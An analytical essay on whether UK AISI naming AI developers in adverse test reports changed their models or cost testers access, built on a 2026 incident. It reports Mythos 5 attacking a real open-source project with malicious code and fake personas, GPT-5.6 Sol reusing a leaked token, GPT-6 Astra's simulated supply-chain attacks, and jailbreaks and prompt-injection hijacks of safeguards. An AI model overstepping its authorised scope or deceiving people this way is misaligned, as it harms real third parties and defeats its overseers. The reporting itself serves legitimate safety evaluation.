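AI developers have announced changes after government testers named their models, most clearly in the summer of 2026. It's much harder to show that being named caused the changes. The developers had usually heard the results privately first, and in 2026 both companies involved had just disclosed similar incidents of their own.

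Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced any change in response to the joint US–UK reports of late 2024. OpenAI had little to respond to, because the institutes published no safeguards results for o1. Anthropic had more to address, since jailbreaks had got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with most harmful requests. Anthropic may have strengthened its safeguards without mentioning the report, in which case nobody outside the company could link the change to the report.

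OpenAI announced a fix in spring 2026 after UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards. Finding it took six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. UK AISI couldn't properly test that version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. Because the fix was in the launch version, OpenAI probably made it in response to the private finding rather than to publicity. It might still have worked harder because it expected UK AISI to publish.

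### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI published its most serious finding about named models on 4 August 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, or simulated networks, which seven models attempted 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, a model acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

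Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from the simulated network, and it wrongly concluded that a real open-source software project was part of the challenge. It then attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software the target relies on) and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. An outsider recognised the code as malicious, and the maintainer never approved it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that vigilant people had narrowly prevented it in several cases.

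UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. Before publishing, UK AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, about the incident and helped it remove what the model had left behind and notify the users the model had contacted. UK AISI also asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the incident.

The test was partly at fault. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, and hadn't told the models what they mustn't do online. In some runs, its instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in seven of the ten runs where it received these instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's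 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain what happened.

In its announcement, UK AISI named only the two models that had taken unsanctioned actions. The other five took none in a combined 44 runs. Readers couldn't tell whether these were rival products or other models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and any developer with a clean result got no public credit for it. A clean result might have been weak evidence, though, because each model had only about nine runs, and a model as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would complete nine runs without an unsanctioned action about one time in eight.

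### Was Mythos 5 really worse than GPT-5.6 Sol?

Counting actions exaggerates the difference between the two models because a single run could produce many actions, so counting runs is fairer. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). If the models were equally prone to this and the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 50.

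However, the runs weren't independent. UK AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused a GitHub access token that "another lab's agent" had left in public. GPT-5.6 Sol's one bad run therefore depended partly on an earlier model's misbehaviour, and the same may be true of some of Mythos 5's nine bad runs.

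The models may also have faced different conditions. UK AISI didn't say in its announcement how many of each model's runs used the new range or the faulty instructions. If Mythos 5 got the impossible version of the task more often, it had more reason to look for a way around the rules.

Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited customers for defensive security work, without the classifiers it builds into its general-release model, Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Testing without filters was therefore somewhat closer to real use for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI stressed that neither model was on sale in the configuration it had tested.

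UK AISI later ran both models through the same simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5 again did much worse. The July comparison was therefore probably right about which model was more dangerous, but 21% and 3% aren't reliable estimates of how much more dangerous it was.

### The press had names this time

Reporters covering the five models labelled by colour in 2024 could write only about chatbots in general, but in August 2026 they could name the companies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* lists a Reuters story headlined "OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also named both companies and attributed most of the behaviour to Mythos 5.

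Reporters could also ask the companies to respond. Both Anthropic and OpenAI talked more about the testing than about any fault in their models. Anthropic told Axios for *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about testing AI agents safely, and that it was investigating the incident itself. OpenAI stressed in its own post that the test conditions didn't reflect ordinary use.

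Some readers blamed the tester. In a blog post the next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that UK AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". He found the models' behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given that UK AISI had switched off their filters and let them onto the internet. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, other commentators wondered whether the incident was a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. That suspicion seems unfounded, since UK AISI reported the incident and looked careless as a result.

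### What the companies and UK AISI changed

OpenAI learned of the incident from UK AISI on 3 August, the day before publication. In its reply on 4 August, it promised to review how it works with outside testers, including how the two sides agree on a test's scope, when to allow internet access or lowered safeguards, and how they report incidents. It didn't promise any change to GPT-5.6 Sol. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the companies involved hadn't fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so a review of procedures was a reasonable response. OpenAI also had less to account for than Anthropic, since only two of the 19 actions involved its model.

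Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) went further, describing changes the company had made over the previous month. It treated the incidents as a failure of operational security and as evidence of two faults in its models. These were "motivated reasoning", in which a model convinces itself that its plan is acceptable, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

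In a longer analysis on 9 September, Anthropic listed some of the resulting changes. It had improved its monitoring, secured the environments in which it trains and tests models, and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It had also added new pre-release tests, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. UK AISI's faulty instructions had accidentally created much the same situation. Anthropic admitted that its earlier pre-release tests hadn't revealed misalignment this severe.

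However, the September analysis covered four incidents other than UK AISI's. In those, Claude models had broken into real systems during tests built by a different partner. Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, before UK AISI published anything. It first described them as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned badly and behaved recklessly.

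UK AISI itself made some of the clearest changes: it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. According to iTnews, UK AISI had also searched about 40,000 records of old tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

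### GPT-6 Astra in simulations

UK AISI next built a safer way to test for this behaviour. Other language models simulated the internet, so the model under test couldn't reach real systems. The testers generated 100 scenarios in which earlier attempts at a hacking challenge had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They recorded whether the model attacked software projects outside the challenge.

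UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks before its release, with the cyber classifiers off, and published the results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model reached the final stage, trying to deliver malicious code, in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, although GPT-5.5 was tested in fewer scenarios.

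The testers then took the ten scenarios that had most often triggered the behaviour and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A business using GPT-6 Astra could add that sentence to its own instructions the same day, but would have had less reason to if UK AISI had hidden the model's name. Because some attacks still occurred, clear instructions aren't enough to prevent them all.

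In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply it ever got was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes even after noting that no human had written the message.

The main doubt about these results is whether GPT-6 Astra had detected that the test environment was simulated. In later tests, its output in 89% of runs described the results it was getting back as fabricated. A model that detects a simulation might attack more freely than it would on the real internet, so the 29% figure could be too high. But some runs ended before the model had finished, which would make the figure too low. Souly and colleagues also thought OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour in ordinary use.

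*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the model's name and score in its headline. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding, 2026) had already reported such attempts on 4 September. UK AISI added a measure of how often this happened, a comparison with older models and evidence of what reduced the behaviour.

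OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any change to GPT-6 Astra in response. It kept working with UK AISI, which had tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra by early December (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). Those tests measured how well the model could hack, so they don't show whether it had become better at staying within the rules.

### Why did newer Claude models behave better?

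On 23 October, Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses of what Mythos 5 had done in July. Anthropic confirmed in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). That was much franker than the company's statement to Axios in August.

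UK AISI's analysis extended the simulated test to eight models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reported how often each one tried to deliver malicious code:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
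| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that the models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) behaved better than it had. XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic thought better alignment training might have contributed, but UK AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models had behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

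Anthropic's September analysis gives the company's explanation some support. Anthropic had found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model hadn't trained on. This is direct evidence that training can help, but the test measured how the model reasons, not how often it attacks anyone.

UK AISI had evidence for its doubt. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could still misbehave when working for a customer. Both explanations could be true, since the same training could make a model more careful and better at spotting tests.

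The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's own re-creation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The rate fell much more sharply in UK AISI's scenarios, from 60% to 1% or less.

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the testers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

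Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also attacked frequently in these replays, in situations where they acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked, and UK AISI thought that might be partly because it suspected a test. Anthropic had therefore probably reduced the fault by October, but had not clearly fixed it.

Nothing in either analysis suggests that Anthropic deliberately trained its models to recognise tests after the bad publicity. Doing so would have resembled IBM reporting a flattering error rate for its face software. Anthropic also gave UK AISI what it needed to look for test recognition, including the models' full raw reasoning.

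### What else could explain the changes?

The order of events makes it hard to credit UK AISI's naming of the models with much of what followed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a security incident of its own |
| 28 July | UK AISI discovers the July incident |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents of its own |
| 3 August | UK AISI tells OpenAI about the July incident |
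| 4 August | UK AISI names Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; OpenAI promises to review outside testing |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces security and training changes |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes its analysis of four incidents of its own |
| 28 September | UK AISI publishes its GPT-6 Astra results |
| 23 October | Anthropic and UK AISI publish analyses of the July incident |

The companies' own incidents are the most convincing rival explanation. Anthropic had already searched roughly 141,000 test records for break-ins before its disclosure on 30 July. It later judged one of the incidents it found to be about as serious as UK AISI's, and that incident involved the same model. Anthropic would therefore have had good reason to improve its monitoring and training even if UK AISI had published nothing. OpenAI's reply on 4 August also covered a second incident, in which another testing partner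 had mistakenly left OpenAI's models connected to the internet.

Private notice probably mattered too, but its effect cannot be separated from that of publicity, because OpenAI received notice only one day before it was publicly named. To measure the effect of a private report, a tester would have to wait much longer before publishing.

Pressure from legislators is harder to assess. The Record reported that the run of announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic had rattled policymakers and raised questions about legal liability. Both companies might have acted quickly to head off new rules. But that pressure came from the whole series of incidents, most of which the companies had disclosed themselves. The British government did not propose powers to inspect AI companies until October, after Anthropic had announced its main changes.

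The dates also make it unlikely that naming caused most of the improvement in Anthropic's models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were ready for testing by 9 September, 36 days after UK AISI named Mythos 5. That might be long enough to adjust a model late in its training, but not to develop a new one. Anthropic had also seen biased reasoning decline across its released models over a longer period. Opus 5.5 is more likely to reflect a response to the summer's events, but UK AISI couldn't tell whether its perfect score came from better alignment or from recognising the test.

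OpenAI's results are another reason for doubt. UK AISI named both companies on 4 August, but OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse in simulations than its predecessor, while Anthropic's did better. This suggests that differences in how the companies train their models mattered more than naming, at least over a few weeks. It doesn't prove that naming has no effect, because OpenAI had faced less criticism and probably had too little time to change Astra.

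Naming probably had more influence on what Anthropic said in public. If UK AISI had blamed an unnamed model from an unnamed company, Anthropic could have studied the records privately and published nothing about them. Once UK AISI had named Mythos 5, silence would have left UK AISI's version as the only public account of what the model had done. Anthropic published a detailed account of its model's dishonesty and agreed on terms that let a few researchers on each side read the unredacted records. It might have done so anyway, since it had voluntarily disclosed incidents of its own in July. But it wasn't always cooperative, and it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI for a time that September.

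## Does naming developers cost testers their access?

If testers publish bad results under developers' names, they could lose some of the early access they depend on. UK AISI takes this risk seriously, judging by its chief scientist's remark to TIME about preserving relationships with labs. In September 2026, Anthropic released a model without letting UK AISI test it, four weeks after UK AISI had named an earlier Anthropic model in its most damaging report. The reported reason was US government policy, and no known source blames the naming.

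### When is it worth letting the testers in?

A developer that can refuse access will grant it only if it expects to be at least as well off as it would be by refusing. Economists call this a participation condition. Here it can be written as:

B + R ≥ C + pL

- B is the benefit of being tested, such as free expert help with finding faults before release.
- R is the cost of being seen to refuse.
- C is the cost of hosting the testers, including staff time and the security risk of sharing an unreleased model.
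- p is the chance that the tests produce an adverse finding.
- L is what the developer loses if the testers publish that finding under its name.

As an invented example, suppose B is 3, C is 1 and L is 10. If nobody would notice a refusal, R is 0, and the developer should grant access only if the chance of an adverse finding is 20% or less. If refusing would harm the developer enough to make R 4, the limit rises to 60%. A developer that expects a 40% chance of an adverse finding would refuse in the first case and agree in the second.

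Anonymized publication reduces L to nearly zero. The developer then grants access however bad it expects the results to be, because the benefit of 3 exceeds the hosting cost of 1. L may not reach zero, since reporters covering the May 2024 results mentioned well-known companies anyway.

The condition is heavily simplified. Naming can also raise B, because a developer whose model does well gets something close to a government endorsement. L depends on how rivals did, and it was probably small for the July 2026 cheating study because all five models cheated. A developer doesn't know p exactly, but it can usually estimate p better than the government can because it has its own test results.

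### The riskiest models would leave first

That private knowledge creates a selection effect. Imagine five developers whose chances of an adverse finding are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with the same invented costs and benefits as before:

| | Developers that grant access | Average chance of an adverse finding among them | Adverse findings expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymized (L = 0) | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
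| Named, refusal costs 4 | 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Named, refusal costs nothing | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |

The named results look best in the bottom row, where testers have lost the most access. Someone who read only those results would think one model in ten had a serious fault, when the true figure was one in two. The government would be misled too, because testers can't privately brief ministers about a model they can't access.

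A developer could also offer its safest model for testing and hold back a riskier one, while still looking cooperative.

Anonymized testing may find more faults but still lead to fewer repairs. If developers fixed every fault published under their names, and the penalty for refusing access were 4, naming would lead to 0.9 repairs. Anonymized testing would then do better only if developers fixed more than 36% of the 2.5 faults it found. With no penalty for refusing, that threshold would fall to 4%. The case for naming therefore depends heavily on whether developers can refuse without anyone noticing.

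### Would a refusal look like bad news?

A well-known reply comes from the economics of disclosure. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news.

Suppose five products have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their sellers can prove the scores at no cost. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume an average score of 3. That would underrate the products with scores of 4 and 5, so their sellers would disclose. Buyers would then know that the silent sellers had scores of 1 to 3, averaging 2, so the seller with 3 would disclose too. The remaining average would be 1.5, so the seller with 2 would follow. Only the seller with the worst score would stay silent, and buyers would know that its score was 1.

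If the public interpreted refusals this way, a risky developer would gain nothing by refusing to be tested. In the invented example, R would rise to 10, the same as the loss from a bad result, and all five developers would grant access even if they were named.

The argument depends on buyers knowing that a seller has something to disclose, and with AI testing they usually don't. The British government won't confirm which models it has access to, and its test of Gemini Ultra stayed secret until TIME reported it. A customer who sees no government result for a model can't tell whether the developer refused access, the testers never asked for it, or the tests found nothing interesting and nobody published them. When MPs asked the government in May 2024 to name any developer that had refused access, they were in effect asking it to raise R.

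A developer's refusal to be tested is also weaker evidence that its model is unsafe when there is an innocent explanation. A company might refuse for security reasons, or because its own government told it to. A developer also has to agree to a test before knowing the score, and someone else will run the test and write it up, possibly badly. Even a developer with a safe model might worry about that, especially after UK AISI's July 2026 tests, in which some of the instructions were wrong.

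### Developers held back before anyone was named

The oldest evidence doesn't fit the theory that naming drives developers away. In the spring of 2024, press reports said that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the early access they had promised. UK AISI had not yet published its results for five models, which it identified by colour instead of name, so the developers weren't reacting to being named, though they might have feared that naming would come later.

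Hosting costs are a better explanation for the companies' delay, because British officials had at first wanted the models' weights. The companies also lost little by waiting until the press noticed.

Access improved within months, and UK AISI tested o1 and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The bad publicity may have helped by making it harder for developers to refuse. But officials had also dropped their request for the weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI had signed their agreements with the US government, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

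### What happened after bad named results?

A better test is whether developers withdrew access after testers had published something unflattering about them by name. There are only a few cases:

| Adverse finding | Developer | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024: jailbreaks defeated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards | Anthropic | UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 in 2025 |
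| July and August 2026: cheating, then unsanctioned actions online | OpenAI | UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September |
| July and August 2026: the same two reports | Anthropic | UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September |
| 28 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulations | OpenAI | UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, by 1 December |

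Access continued in three of the four cases. The GPT-6 Astra case is the most informative because OpenAI had a lot to lose. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability on the company's own scale. OpenAI still let UK AISI test it without its cyber classifiers, within a month of UK AISI naming GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides may have arranged this test before August, but OpenAI didn't cancel it.

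UK AISI's published results then embarrassed OpenAI by contradicting a selling point of its newest model, Astra. OpenAI had written that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In UK AISI's simulations, however, Astra attacked outside software projects much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations ran different tests, so both could have reported their own results accurately. OpenAI continued to work with UK AISI despite the public contradiction.

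Developers of open-weight models have less control over testers' access, but they could stop publishing their weights. DeepSeek still published the weights of its V4 Pro model in the spring after CAISI's harsh report of September 2025.

These cases provide little evidence about developers that avoided testing. UK AISI's named reports on American models since 2025 have covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. If another company had refused access because it feared being named, the refusal would not appear in the table. The selection effect would cause such refusals, so a short list of cooperative companies can't rule it out.

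A developer could also keep allowing tests but cooperate less, by offering a shorter testing period or withholding the model's raw reasoning. Outsiders would rarely notice. In the one case they can check, however, Anthropic gave UK AISI its models' full raw reasoning for the October 2026 analysis.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's refusal came on 1 September 2026, when it launched Mythos 5.1 without pre-release testing by UK AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called it the first time the company had bypassed the institute. That is probably true only of models released since mid-2024, because Anthropic may have been among the three developers that provided access late before then.

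Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was coordinating with the US government to bring in more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The announcement didn't mention UK AISI's August report. The Cabinet Office told the press that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic, but *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and inside UK AISI.

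UK AISI lost less access than the headlines suggested. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which it released for general use with extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. UK AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 as a paying customer, but it had no chance to test the model before launch and no access to a version that would attempt dangerous tasks without a jailbreak.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to *White House wants US review before UK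 AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

A senior US official gave Politico the reason: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) summarised the aim as making sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

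### Was the naming to blame?

The timing fits the theory that being named led Anthropic to withhold access. UK AISI named Mythos 5 on 4 August, and Anthropic withheld the next Mythos model four weeks later. It also fits that Anthropic held back and the other company did not. UK AISI had attributed nearly all the unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's model, and a developer that has just had a very bad result might reasonably expect another.

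But the US government had begun restricting foreign access before August. In June it barred anyone who wasn't a US national from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). Jones attributed this to the Commerce Department's concern that users could get past the models' guardrails. The government later lifted the restrictions, and UK AISI was running Mythos 5 by late July.

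By then the White House was also choosing who could use new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story from 17 July that cited two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously picked the early users of their strongest models themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government. The policy was already in force before UK AISI's August report, so the report can't have caused it.

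The participation condition has no place for this kind of pressure, because it assumes that the developer is free to choose. The simplest repair is to add a term, G, for the cost of defying its own government:

B + R ≥ C + pL + G

With the same invented numbers and a refusal cost of 4, a developer with only a 10% chance of an adverse finding would normally grant access, but it would refuse if G were greater than 5. That refusal would give no information about how safe its model was, so the public would have no reason to treat it as bad news.

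The public mostly didn't assume that Anthropic was hiding a dangerous model. Ruberry described British fears that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier models. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described a "protectionist" trend among US developers. Both were worried about who gets to test American models, and neither led with the possibility that Anthropic was concealing a danger. Anthropic probably lost some goodwill in London by refusing, but much less than one would expect from Grossman and Milgrom's argument.

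Anthropic also had more reason than OpenAI to please Washington, because it had been through the June restrictions and the Pentagon was still calling it a supply-chain risk. On the day Mythos 5.1 came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Axios that the company had "done what we asked", according to the blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026). This difference could explain why Anthropic held back its model and OpenAI didn't, even if the naming had no effect.

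The official's account doesn't explain how UK AISI was able to test GPT-6 Astra before 3 September if the policy covered every new frontier model. Most likely, the policy let the US test new models first and its partners afterwards. The blog post lists the US government among Astra's first testers, so the US review may have finished early enough for UK AISI to test the model too. But nobody has published the policy, and the White House request became public more than three weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, so it isn't certain that Washington had made the same request about that model. Anthropic might have made the decision itself and used the US restrictions as a convenient reason.

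If Anthropic did decide for itself, it could have been concerned about UK AISI's security rather than its publicity. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident, so it couldn't have run its full set on Mythos 5.1 in early September. Anthropic was also tightening its rules for outside testers around then. Any of this could have delayed access even if UK AISI had never named a developer.

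Fear of another bad result is a weaker explanation for Mythos 5.1 than for most models, because it behaved much better than Mythos 5 both in Anthropic's own tests and in UK AISI's later simulations. Anthropic couldn't have known UK AISI's results in advance, but it probably expected an improvement. A company worried about its reputation would have had good reason to let UK AISI confirm that improvement.

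No source appears to tie the refusal to the August report. Jones covered the refusal five weeks after the naming and didn't connect the two. UK AISI wrote in the August report that it would continue to work closely with Anthropic and OpenAI to investigate the incident, and the joint publications in October suggest that it did. Anthropic would have had little reason to admit to retaliation, so the lack of a public link doesn't prove there was none. But only the timing and the choice of company support the retaliation theory, and US policy can explain both.

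### What did UK AISI receive afterwards?

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times, in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted this as a softer American stance on international AI safety work. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI would keep its early access. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change himself and also gave some credit to a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles.

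How the dispute ended is further evidence about its cause. If the companies had stayed away because they disliked being named, a change of mind in Washington wouldn't have been enough to bring them back. Within two weeks, UK AISI published results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, naming both, and on 1 December it named GPT-6.2 Astra. The British and American governments haven't published the terms of their understanding. Those terms might limit what UK AISI can publish, but they evidently allow it to name models.

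It's less clear whether UK AISI has its old access back. Opus 5.5 had been on sale for a month when UK AISI published its results, and Mythos 5.1 had been out for longer, so the results don't show that it tested either model before release. The GPT-6.2 Astra tests required OpenAI's help to switch off the safeguards, but that isn't the same as early access. Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

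## Can testers get faults fixed without naming the developer, or by naming it later?

Testers have options between hiding a developer's name for good and publishing it immediately. They can report a fault privately and let the developer decide what to do, as UK AISI did with the makers of the five models it identified only by colour. They can also set a date for going public. Aviation authorities have a neutral body collect reports and remove the names. Legislators can also make testing or publication compulsory, so that a developer can't avoid a bad result by refusing access.

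### Private reports and the fixes of September 2025

The best evidence on private reporting comes from the companies that received the reports. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described faults that UK AISI and CAISI had found in their systems, and what the companies had done about them.

The fastest repair was to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites and software on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws in it. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. CAISI thought at first that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed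 the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse needed months of work. UK AISI began attacking them in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its software, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers, but it didn't say how long each repair took. By the end, a universal jailbreak was still possible, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried.

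Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives no repair times. The testers got past early versions of its classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched this. They also built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in code. Anthropic decided that blocking this one attack wasn't enough, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class. When it published, it was still addressing another universal jailbreak, which the testers had produced with an automated system.

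So developers sometimes fix serious faults quickly without public pressure. But these two companies had volunteered for the tests, and the one-day repair was to conventional software flaws, which are usually easier to fix than a model's susceptibility to manipulative prompts. The companies also chose when to tell their customers. CAISI attacked the released version of ChatGPT agent in July, when people were probably already using the flawed product, and customers learned about the flaws in September.

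### Who can check that a fault is fixed?

Outsiders can't check much of this. NIST credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but sent readers to the companies' blog posts for the details, and the UK AI Security Institute did the same. OpenAI reported how often the attack on ChatGPT agent worked before the fix, but not how often it worked afterward. Anthropic gave no success rates. The exact steps of the attacks are secret, and probably should be, so customers can't repeat them either.

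Testers can check whether a fault has been fixed, as long as the developer keeps giving them access. OpenAI reported that UK AISI considered its safeguards "substantially strengthened", and UK AISI could have objected publicly if that was wrong. This is some reassurance, although an objection would have strained a relationship that UK AISI wanted to keep. The checking also failed the following spring, when UK AISI couldn't properly test the launch version of GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had announced a fix.

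Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that outside assessments disclose the system tested, the methods and resources used, and the checks made on the results. The September 2025 accounts omit how many hours the government testers spent, so readers can't tell how much harder the attacks had become.

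### Coordinated disclosure: a private report with a deadline

Software security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. If they publish a flaw at once, criminals can use it before the vendor has a patch, but if they tell only the vendor, it may do nothing. Their usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor first and the public later, generally after a set time or a fix. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearing house for reports of software flaws, normally gives vendors 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives them 90.

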